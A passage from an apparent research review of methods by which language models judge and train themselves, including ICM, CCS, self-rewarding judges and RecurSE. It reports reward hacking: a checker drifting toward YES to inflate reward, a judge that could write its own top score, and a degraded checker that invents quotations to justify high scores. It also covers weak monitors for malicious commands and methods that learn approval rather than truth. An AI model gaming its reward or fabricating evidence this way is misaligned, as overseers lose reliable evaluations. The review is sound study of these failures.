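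Wen and colleagues responded by checking the reasoning as well as the answer. They counted an attempt as a success only if both were right, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning several times. When they counted only final answers, the untrained model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. With the stricter count, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts, but it had little or no advantage on three other benchmarks.

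This result relies on a model to judge the solutions, and the judge might have favored the trained model's style. Wen and colleagues read some of the solutions themselves and agreed with the judge's rejections. They also found an advantage for the trained model in programming, where tests check the solutions and lucky guesses are rare. That trained model started from one that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, which may explain why the result differs from Yue and colleagues'.

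Guessing is a problem when few answers are possible. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved every one. A program that picked one of the 30 values at random would solve nearly 99% of them with 128 attempts per problem. Dragoi and colleagues prefer to count the problems a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts, such as 20% or 80%. This measures reliability, which sharpening also improves, so a higher count at 80% doesn't show that the model has learned anything new.

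Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. During ordinary training, the model began to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts on average will go unsolved in 256 attempts 77% of the time.

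Chen and colleagues' other experiment is more convincing. Ordinary training is mostly on problems the model already solves at least once in eight attempts, and those are almost certain to count as solved in 256. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on difficult tests. A refined version of the method raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, though that is only three more problems out of 30. On two larger sets of hard problems, the refined method only matched the untrained model.

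By late 2026, the dispute had narrowed but was not settled. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that training helps when the model's most common answer is right and does harm when the right answer is in the minority. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which outputs the model favoured but left its internal representation of arithmetic errors much the same. By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary training stalls because it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem is wrong, and that a better-chosen sequence of problems can overcome this. The evidence suggests that ordinary training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, but that reinforcement learning isn't inherently limited to this. All of these experiments used correct answers,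 so they don't show that a closed loop can also go beyond existing solutions.

### An ability to predict a judge's scores

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, looked for an existing ability in judging itself. They had Qwen3-4B-Base answer open-ended prompts and predict how GPT-5.4 would score each answer from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The model had only gone through pretraining, and a few examples in the prompt showed it the format. The researchers measured its predictions by

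calibration = (1 − MAE/9)²,

where MAE is the mean absolute error, the average number of points by which a prediction misses.

Before any further training, calibration was 0.63 on the main test set, which corresponds to an error of roughly 1.8 points, and between 0.50 and 0.70 on three others. GPT-5.4's score was among the model's five likeliest choices 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because most of GPT-5.4's scores fell in the middle of the range, so a model could do fairly well by always predicting a middling score. The untrained model was worst at the extremes, so some of its apparent skill may have come from favoring middling scores.

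Zhang and colleagues then alternated reinforcement learning, which rewarded good answers and accurate predictions, with fine-tuning on GPT-5.4's actual scores. The fine-tuning changed only how the model predicted scores, and its examples deliberately included very high and very low ones. After 15 rounds on the same 160 prompts, the average error had fallen by between 0.25 and 0.66 points, depending on the test set. Calibration on the main set rose to 0.73, and the predictions were now calibrated across the whole range of scores. Reinforcement learning alone, on about 5,000 prompts, reached only 0.68.

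Several controls support the result. Predictions moved closer to the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which were not used in training, and the method also worked on a Llama model. When the researchers picked the fine-tuning examples at random instead of balancing high and low scores, calibration fell by about 0.01 to 0.02. But they ran each condition only once and had no human scores for comparison.

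Training used only 160 prompts, but the model wrote new answers in every round and GPT-5.4 scored them on five scales, which makes more than ten thousand scores. The small number of prompts is therefore weaker evidence than Zhang and colleagues take it to be that training drew out an ability the model already had. Because the scores were a large outside signal, the study also isn't an example of a closed loop. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how strict GPT-5.4 is. A model that always predicts one point too high can cut its error by half or more by learning a single correction, which would also help it predict the scores of other equally strict judges. The result before training is thus better evidence of an existing ability than the gain afterwards.

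### Tests that work for judges

Zhang and colleagues' model chose from ten scores, but many judges give only a yes or no verdict, and pass@k is close to useless for them. Ten random yes-or-no guesses include the right verdict 99.9% of the time, since the chance that all ten are wrong is 1 in 1,024. Pass@k would count nearly every question as solved for an untrained judge, as long as its verdicts sometimes varied between samples. Training that made the verdicts more consistent would lower pass@k even if it also made them much more accurate.

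Having so few options weakens the reward too. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that the number of options determines how often faulty reasoning reaches the right answer by luck. With two options, faulty reasoning gets the right answer about half the time and earns a full reward.

A better comparison is the untrained judge's majority verdict, since sharpening alone can't make single verdicts more accurate than that. If the untrained judge's majority is right on 60% of questions and the trained judge reaches 70%, something other than sharpening must explain the extra ten points. Counting the questions on which the majority changed also helps, because training can correct some verdicts and spoil as many others without changing overall accuracy.

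A trained judge can beat the untrained judge's majority vote without having learned a new skill. Voting doesn't remove position bias, for instance, but training could fix it with one simple rule. Researchers should therefore collect the untrained judge's votes with the responses in both orders. Training may also lead the judge to use a helpful method more often, as it did with Qwen's use of Python, and so reveal knowledge that the judge didn't use in its earlier votes.

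Asking the judge to find the error makes it much harder to succeed by guessing. If a solution has 20 steps, a random guess finds the first wrong one 5% of the time, and ten guesses include it 40% of the time. Success within a few attempts is therefore some evidence of ability, but 100 guesses would include the right step more than 99% of the time. This test exposes judges that reject a solution for the wrong reason, but someone has to mark the errors first, and a judge may still pick the right step without understanding what is wrong with it. If an untrained judge can already find the errors, training probably didn't create that skill, though a judge that fails may still have the skill and need a better prompt.

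Putting a few labelled examples in the untrained judge's prompt can help test whether it already had the ability. Sixteen yes/no labels carry at most 16 bits, far too little to teach a model how to check a proof, but perhaps enough to show it what standard to apply. If the untrained judge then matches the trained one, most of the ability was there already. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that in research on reasoning, a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a few examples in its prompt. If the untrained judge still does badly, it may lack the skill, or the examples may have failed to bring it out.

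Researchers can also test the judge on a kind of task that it didn't meet in training. Improvement on such a task can't come from memorised answers to the training questions, and is less likely to come from a quirk of the training data. In Dragoi and colleagues' experiments, the best method of training on correct answers raised solvers' accuracy on unfamiliar variants of mathematics problems from 8% to 28%. But a general habit can transfer as easily as a new skill. For example, a judge that has learned to work out its own answer before reading the one it is judging may improve at both mathematics and programming, even though it could have done this before training if asked. A failure to transfer doesn't show that the judge learned nothing, either. Wen and colleagues trained a solver only on problems with whole-number answers, and it improved on competition mathematics but not on a set with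 many physics questions.

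## Labelling data by making a model's answers agree with each other

Majority voting compares a model's answers to a single question, but answers to different questions can also support or contradict one another. If a judge accepts two solutions to the same sum that end in different numbers, at least one verdict must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right number. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) uses such relations to label a whole dataset, which can then be used to train a judge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and reported that its labels were about as good for training as correct ones.

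### How the search for labels works

ICM starts from a model that has only gone through pretraining and a list of claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It looks for the set D of true/false labels with the highest score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

The second term, I(D), counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other. The first is the *mutual predictability* of the labels,

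P(D) = Σ_i log P_θ(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled claims),

where y_i is the label of claim x_i and α sets how much this term counts. To compute one part of the sum, the algorithm puts the other claims and their labels into the prompt and reads off the probability that the model gives to the label it left out. The total is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can pick up from examples.

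Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims. The first two are that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. The other two are that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Only one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four possible labellings. One favours honesty and cheating, and another favours lying and correct code. The model predicts the labels in these two poorly. The remaining two favour either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating. They are exact opposites, and each follows a single rule. Only the model's understanding of the word "harmless" favours the right one.

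Mutual predictability alone has a trivial solution, which is to label every example "true", because each label is then easy to predict from the rest. To prevent this for pairs of responses, the method adds the rule that A and B can't each be better than the other. Without that rule, the search on one dataset of pairs almost always ended by giving every example the same label. For mathematics, the rule is that two solutions with different answers can't both be right, but this still allows every solution to be labelled wrong.

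With 2,560 claims there are 2^2560 labellings, far too many to try, so ICM uses a method based on *simulated annealing*:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim, favouring those with logical ties to claims that already have labels, and give it the label the model considers most probable given the others.
3. Repair any contradictions by trying the permitted combinations for the two claims involved.
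4. Keep the change if the score has risen. If it has fallen by an amount Δ, keep the change with probability e^{−Δ/T}.

T starts at 10 and shrinks. At the start, the search keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 61% of the time, but after a thousand steps it does so only about 2% of the time. The search can also return to a claim and relabel it, so it can correct early mistakes. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the initial labels wrong, the final accuracy dropped only moderately.

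### Results on four tasks

The researchers trained or prompted Llama 3.1 models with ICM's labels, and compared the results with those from the datasets' own labels and from GPT-4o's labels. The datasets' labels were correct answers for three of the tasks. For helpfulness, each label was one person's opinion of a pair, while the test used the majority opinion of four people.

| Task | Dataset labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels |
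|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical correctness (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

Before this, the base models had scored 48% on the mathematics task, 60% on truthfulness and 50% on helpfulness.

In the gender task, the model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. Five people who tried the task were right 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the model. A method that relied on those people's labels would have passed their mistakes on to the model. The model's pretraining data presumably included far more writing by men and women than any of the five had read, so the model may have already learned the differences and only needed training to use them for this task.

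Another comparison supports this reading. Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Prompts with these labels worked substantially worse than prompts with ICM's. If labels helped only by giving the model facts about individual claims, equally accurate labels should have worked about equally well. ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit a concept the model already has, so the model can pick it up more easily.

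The poem test was designed so that ICM would fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun. The hidden standard was that the poem with the sun is better, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. One bit of outside information, "prefer the sun", would have solved the task, but agreement among the model's verdicts could not supply it.

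Wen and colleagues also used the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, then trained a reward model on the labels. Because the examples were too long to fit together in a prompt, they split the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one part, relabelled that part, and repeated. They trained a second reward model on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production, and used each reward model to train an assistant. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus rated the two assistants about equally on average, but it rated the ICM assistant higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

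The two reward models were less evenly matched as judges. On RewardBench, the model trained on 5,000 human labels did better than the ICM model, which averaged 79%. Much of the difference came from two hard subsets, where the model trained on 5,000 labels reached 66% and most of the others were close to chance. The ICM model beat a model trained on 512 human labels by 6%, so the method looks most useful when good labels are scarce.

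### Simpler methods and a leak

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of ICM produced the gains. They first put a couple of examples with random labels into the prompt. This alone closed 53–93% of the gap between the model's accuracy with no examples and with many correctly labelled ones. As with coin-flip rewards, much of the improvement didn't depend on correct labels. The examples must have helped by showing the model what kind of task it faced.

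They then had the model label some claims, used those labels as examples for the next round, and removed contradictions between rounds. This closed 83–100% of the gap without any search for the highest score. Correct labels regained their advantage when the training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000. Fine-tuning on them gained roughly another ten points, while most of the unsupervised methods gained nothing and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger sets of correct labels taught the model something new, which its own labels couldn't do. They didn't run ICM itself on the larger sets.

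They also found that the truthfulness result depended on information from outside the model, because the consistency rule for TruthfulQA came from the answer key. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if they were both true or both false, and opposite labels otherwise. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all marked false. The model can easily reject the first three because they are capitals, and the rule then forces it to reject Saint Petersburg too. For a question with four proposed answers, the rule supplies up to three of the four bits needed to label them.

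The other results also have weaknesses. Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM using the published code and settings that its developers confirmed. The accuracy of its helpfulness labels rose to about 75%, then fell to 46%. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and then fell to 60%. With a slightly different prompt, their base model was right about 75% of the time on that task before they applied any of these methods, so much of the reported improvement to 80% may have come from fixing a poor prompt.

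### Coherence as a short description

Why should labels that predict each other be true? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation based on description length. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers y_1, …, y_n as

χ = Σ_k log₂ P(y_k | y_1, …, y_{k−1}),

where each answer's probability depends on the ones before it. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set, and −χ is the number of bits needed to write the set down using a code based on the model's probabilities. Answers that follow one rule are cheap to describe, because the early ones reveal the rule and the rest follow from it. Unrelated or conflicting answers need more bits.

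In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest use four combinations of other sauces, with 17.5% of people choosing each. A model asked only about burgers should name mustard, which 35% of people use, and a model asked only about fries should name ketchup, which 35% also use. But only 17.5% of people choose that pair, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent set of answers. Choosing the most likely answer to each question separately misses it, just as choosing the most likely word at each step can miss the most likely response.

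ICM's score differs slightly because it predicts each answer from all the others, including later ones. This means it can give an unlikely set of answers a higher score than a likelier one if the unlikely answers imply each other. For example, mayonnaise on fries and mayonnaise on burgers each follow with certainty from the other, so the pair has the highest possible mutual predictability. It would keep that score even if only 2% of people liked mayonnaise, although it would then be much less probable than mustard and ketchup. Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to agree when there are so many answers that adding more hardly changes the predictions.

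Their main theorem is about learning from N labelled examples and any number of unlabelled questions. The learner picks the set of answers with the best training accuracy after a penalty for description length under some prior 𝒫. Write L for log₂(1/δ), where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Leaving out small corrections, the proof gives

accuracy ≥ E_Q[accuracy] − √(2L/N) − √(2/(NL)) · (H[Q] + KL[Q‖𝒫]).

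Q can be any distribution over complete sets of answers, and the first term is the average accuracy of sets drawn from it. H[Q] is the entropy of Q, and KL[Q‖𝒫] is the average number of extra bits needed to describe draws from Q with a code designed for 𝒫. (The published statement has the opposite sign on H[Q], but this doesn't affect the choice of prior.) If Q is the distribution that produced the data, the guarantee is strongest when 𝒫 is as close to Q as possible. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available.

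The theorem requires L to be much larger than the description length. Suppose that the answers take 100 bits to describe on average, L is 1,000 and there are 10,000 labels. The second term of the bound then lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 45 points whatever the prior, and the term that depends on the prior lowers it by about four. The guarantee also covers outcomes with a probability as low as 2^−1000. Qiu and colleagues stress that the method with the best worst-case bound may not be the best in practice, and they didn't compare their penalty with others. They also assume that the order of the examples doesn't affect the model's probabilities, which is only roughly true of language models.

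A larger difficulty is that ICM has no labelled examples for its task, and the theorem guarantees nothing when N is zero. Qiu and colleagues reply that the pretrained model was already trained on an enormous dataset, so answers that are probable under it must fit that data too. They write that "the supervised signal is already embedded in the pretrained prior". They state the exact equivalence as a conjecture, but the general idea is consistent with the data processing inequality. This idea also implies that where people's texts are systematically wrong, the most coherent answers may be wrong in the same way.

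The search could settle on a coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues say that pretraining makes most such sets of answers improbable, provided that the truth is easier to describe than an average set drawn from the prior. This condition is necessary for the search to choose the truth, but not sufficient. Suppose the model gives a coherent falsehood a probability of 50% and the truth 30%, with the remaining 20% spread evenly over twenty other possibilities. The truth then takes 1.7 bits to describe and the average is about 2.3, so the condition is met. But the falsehood takes only one bit, so the search would choose it.

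Their experiments show that measuring coherence can draw out information absent from a model's separate judgments, but can also mislead. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of related mathematics problems. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored them separately. But when the researchers used the same model to measure how much the solutions in a group helped to predict each other, the honest ones scored higher.

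In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to twelve scientific and four emotional questions, each time with its other answers in view. The answers gradually became more alike in tone, with the scientific ones taking on the style of the emotional ones. It came to describe photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they picked this setup because it showed the effect most clearly.

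### Witnesses and newspapers

In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis considered several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Even if each report deserves little trust on its own, together they can make the story highly probable, because the witnesses would be very unlikely to agree if it were false.

Suppose that one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime. Each witness names the culprit 60% of the time, and otherwise is equally likely to name any of the nine innocent suspects, so each innocent suspect has a 4.4% chance of being named. After one report, the suspect named is guilty with probability 60%. If a second, independent witness names the same person, the probability becomes

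0.6² / (0.6² + 9 × 0.044²) ≈ 0.95.

Two witnesses are both right 36% of the time, but they make the same mistake less than 2% of the time.

If the second witness repeats what the first one said, the probability stays at 60%. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared a similar mistake to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. If the second witness copies the first half of the time and otherwise reports independently, agreement raises the probability only to 70%.

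Independence is not enough either. If the witnesses choose names at random, each is right 10% of the time, and the suspect they agree on is still guilty with probability 10%. So Lewis required each report to have some credibility of its own. As in majority voting, agreement also means less when there are few possible answers, and true-or-false labels have only two. If there are two suspects instead of ten, and two independent witnesses are each right 60% of the time, the suspect they agree on is guilty with probability 69%.

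Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Erik Olsson (2005) proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, even if the witnesses are independent and equally reliable. Whether agreement supports a story also depends on the witnesses and on how likely the story was beforehand.

In ICM, all the reports come from the same weights. That doesn't make every label a copy. A model that slips in one sum may get the next one right, so its verdicts on many sums can provide partly separate evidence about which rule fits them all. But verdicts that share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, resemble copies of one newspaper. Mutual predictability can't distinguish the two cases. It measures how well labels predict each other, and nothing predicts a report better than a copy of it. (Using several models doesn't guarantee independence,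 since they may share errors.)

### Consistent features other than truth

The hope that consistency might single out truth is older than ICM. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for it in a model's internal activity. For each yes/no question, their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), gives the model the question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A simple classifier reads the internal activity in each case and outputs a probability that the statement is true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training minimises

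[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term prevents the classifier from answering 0.5 to everything. The method uses no labels and doesn't change the model's weights. Burns and colleagues argued that truth satisfies these conditions and that few other features in a language model are likely to.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a similar classifier trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues tried to mislead one model by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the CCS classifier's stayed above 82%. However, the formula doesn't determine which answers are true, because a perfectly consistent classifier gets the same score if its "true" and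 "false" labels are swapped. Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever labelling was more accurate, so one bit of information came from the answer key. They also suggested a way to choose between the two labellings without an answer key.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the conditions are far less selective than Burns and colleagues had hoped. Take any yes/no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, and let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term becomes [h − h]² = 0, and the second is zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. Every such feature therefore gets a perfect score, even if it has nothing to do with the correct answer, because the conditions only constrain how the two probabilities relate to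 each other.

The proof shows that such classifiers exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The CCS classifier's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to 50%, and in many runs it had learned to tell perfectly which word had been added. They then replaced the word with a statement that Alice, a fictional expert, "thinks it is positive" or negative. CCS and two simpler methods learned to predict Alice's opinion. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's general outlook without giving her view of each text, and almost half of the CCS classifiers still learned her opinion on the topic her outlook affected.

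Alice's opinion is a harder problem than the word "Banana" because a person's opinions may be as consistent as the truth, and a language model has to represent them to predict what people write. In a post about the work, Farquhar and colleagues gave a 70% chance that consistency-based methods in general would not be directly helpful.

Wen and colleagues believe that mutual predictability overcomes this objection, and ICM did beat CCS by 10 to 28 points on mathematics, truthfulness and helpfulness, though the truthfulness comparison includes the leak. But mutual predictability doesn't rule out Banana. If every claim that ends in "Banana" has the label "true" and every other claim has "false", a model can easily learn the pattern from examples and predict the rest. ICM probably gets better protection from prompting the model to judge whether a claim is true, which favours labels based on truth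 from the start. Whether this is enough depends on how noticeable the competing feature is.

### Tests with distracting features

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with more realistic distractions. They used CCS, other unsupervised classifiers, and a method that feeds a model's labels back into its prompt. They didn't run ICM itself, but earlier work had found that the last method was about as accurate as ICM, and it needs less compute.

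They first took correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and added a feature unrelated to correctness. When the prompt showed a character agreeing with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of verb tense by less than two. The loss seems to depend on how salient the feature is to the model. Language models are sensitive to people's opinions, so a judge trained this way may learn to track whether someone approves of a solution instead of whether it is correct.

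The next test used political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's labels matched political leaning better than factual accuracy. When it asked about factual accuracy, the labels from nearly all the methods, including the stand-in for ICM, still matched political leaning better. The stand-in did better in another test, where the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit. Its labels matched sexual explicitness better than toxicity, while the other methods' labels matched toxicity about as well or better.

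Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good judge would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. They measured what share of the variation in each method's scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean equal confidence on both, and no unsupervised method reached 60%. Making answers consistent does little to lower a judge's confidence on questions that have no answer, and CCS explicitly rewards confidence.

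Monitoring for rare dangers is also difficult because most of the available examples are harmless. The researchers tested how well each method separated safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, by measuring how often it scored a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing gives 50%. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them exceeded 75%. The best result, 87%, came from a classifier that had not been trained on the commands, but on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It used the internal activity of a 70-billion-parameter model as its input. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the same approach reached only 67%.

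## Judges that grade their own judgments

ICM checks whether a judge's verdicts fit together, but not whether the reasoning behind them is sound. A judge that writes out its reasoning may misread a response or skip part of the question, and the same model may detect the mistake when it rereads the judgment. Researchers have therefore had models grade their own judgments and trained them on the grades. Unlike *J-Zero*, which fixes in advance which answer in a pair counts as better, these methods use the model's own grades to determine which judgments are good.

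### The first attempts

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters judge its own answers, though not yet its own judgments. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and gave each answer three scores out of 5. The researchers then trained it to prefer the answer with the highest average score to the one with the lowest. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers had also become more than twice as long.

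Yuan and colleagues measured judging separately, by how often the model ranked two responses in the same order as people did. A model trained only on 3,200 human-written answers agreed with people 65.1% of the time. Adding 1,630 examples of judging raised agreement to 78.7%. The model had written the reasoning in those examples, but the researchers kept only examples whose scores matched human rankings. The two rounds of self-training raised agreement to 80.4% and then 81.7%.

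Human rankings thus account for 13.6 of the 16.6 points. The other three points are hard to distinguish from chance on a test of 541 examples. If they are real, they were a by-product of learning to answer better, as in Pang and colleagues' experiment, because the self-training data contained answers but no judgments.

The loop barely worked without the human-ranked examples, because the model gave most answers a 4. Few pairs had different scores, so the first round produced 541 usable pairs instead of 3,964. Yuan and colleagues stopped after the second round and expected further gains to level off.

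*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) added training for the judge itself. The starting model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fine-tuned on the same human-ranked examples. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to a prompt and judged each answer 11 times. For the answer whose scores varied most, the same model then acted as a *meta-judge*, comparing the judgments in pairs and choosing which was more accurate. The judgments that did best and worst in these comparisons became a preference pair for training the judge.

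The model's answers improved over four rounds, with their length-adjusted win rate rising from 22.9% to 39.4%. A similar run that didn't train the judge reached 35.5%. The model's judging improved only briefly. Its agreement with human rankings was 63.2% before the loop and 57.7%, 66.6%, 63.4% and 63.0% after the four rounds. On pairs of answers where GPT-4 had a clear preference, its agreement with GPT-4 ended at 57.4%, slightly above the original Llama model's 56.0%.

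Much of the trouble came from the meta-judge. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. Its choice was then almost fully predictable from the two scores, so it added at most 0.16 bits of information beyond them, down from 0.95. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average for answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds and used the last two to train only the model's answering.

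### How RecurSE works

In *RecurSE* (Liu et al., August 2026), the model scores the reasoning in each judgment instead of comparing judgments. Most of the experiments used Qwen3.5-9B.

The judge reads a conversation, a response and a *rubric*, which is a list of yes/no criteria. For one test prompt, for example, the response must give the number of paths across a grid and begin every sentence with "highway". The criteria are whether every sentence begins that way and whether the response addresses the mathematical question. The judge discusses each criterion and ends with a numbered list of YES and NO verdicts.

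For each response, the judge writes eight such judgments. A *checker*, a copy of the judge with the same weights, then reads one of the judgments along with everything the judge read, and scores that judgment from 0 to 4. A 4 means all the verdicts are right and the explanation is clear, a 2 means about half the verdicts are right, and a 0 means all the verdicts are wrong and the explanation is very poor. The checker has no answer key, so it must work out itself which verdicts are right.

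Training depends only on how the eight scores compare with each other. Each judgment i gets an advantage

A_i = (s_i − μ)/σ,

where s_i is its score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group. If the scores are 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The judgments that scored 4 get an advantage of +1.41 and become more probable, those that scored 2 get −1.41 and become less probable, and the rest have no effect. If all eight judgments get the same score, the model learns nothing from that response.

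The checker also gets the new weights after every update. Training never acts on the checker's output, so the checker changes only as a side effect of training the judge. Liu and colleagues exclude any judgment containing the markers that surround the checker's final score, because otherwise the judge could learn to write a score of 4 for itself between those markers.

### Why the two roles needed different output formats

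In another version of the method, the checker also answered YES or NO. For each criterion it said whether the judge had decided correctly, and the reward was the share of YES answers. Liu and colleagues compared the two versions between steps 10 and 100 of training:

| Checker's output | Judge's verdicts that were YES | Reward (0 to 1) | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES or NO for each criterion | 73.0% → 79.1% | 0.465 → 0.698 | 72.9% → 73.0% |
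| One score from 0 to 4 | 70.7% → 69.5% | 0.484 → 0.656 | 72.4% → 78.7% |

With the YES/NO checker, the reward rose by half but accuracy did not change. The accuracies here aren't comparable with the main results below, where the same model starts at 60.8%.

Liu and colleagues explain this by splitting the checker's score S into parts,

S = aU + bB + ε,

where U is the real quality of the reasoning, B is the tendency to write YES, and ε is noise. Language models tend to repeat patterns from the text in front of them, so a checker that reads a judgment full of YES verdicts is more likely to write YES itself. Judgments with more YES verdicts then score higher than others in their group, and training makes YES more probable. Because the checker has the same weights, it also becomes more inclined to write YES, and the reward climbs further. With a score from 0 to 4, the checker can't raise the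 reward by repeating the judge's word, so b should be much smaller. This differs from the problem that Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, describes, where a solver learns to write wrong answers that its judge accepts.

The experiment shows that changing the format worked, but not why. The 0–4 checker also graded the explanation and gave one overall score instead of a verdict on each criterion, and either difference could have helped. A checker that wrote A or B for each criterion would have tested the copying explanation more directly.

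### Gains that outlasted the judge's usefulness

The main test was a set of 100 prompts with about 250 criteria, chosen because they were hard. Other models proposed the correct verdicts and people checked them. Liu and colleagues also scored the judge on the complete rubrics for the same prompts and on four outside tests. HealthBench uses doctors' verdicts on medical responses, RubricBench uses preferences between two responses, and ProfBench uses detailed rubrics for professional work. The fourth test measures how well the judge's scores for summaries correlate with human ratings.

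| Test | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Complete rubrics | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| RubricBench | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| ProfBench | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| Summaries (correlation) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

At step 130, every result was better than before training, though the outside tests improved by much less than the 12.9 points gained on the hard criteria. Over the next 70 steps, accuracy on the hard criteria kept rising while every other result fell, three of them below their starting values. A judge that only became stricter would show this later pattern if responses fail hard criteria more often than easy ones. Strictness alone is less likely to explain the earlier gains, since accuracy on the complete rubrics rose too.

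Liu and colleagues found that the checker had deteriorated. They compared its scores with the scores it should have given, based on how many of the judge's verdicts were right. At the start, it gave exactly the right score 21.5% of the time, about as often as random guessing among five scores. This rose to 48.2% at step 130, then fell to 36.0% by step 200. Late in training, the checker gave 3s and 4s to mediocre judgments and sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score. Wu and colleagues' meta-judge had similarly become too generous.

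Part of the checker's improvement came from giving a readable score more often. The share of its outputs with no readable score fell from 13% at the start to 4% at step 130, while its average error fell from 1.64 points to 1.03. Liu and colleagues counted each unreadable output as an error of 4 points, so the drop in unreadable outputs could account for about 0.36 of the 0.61-point improvement.

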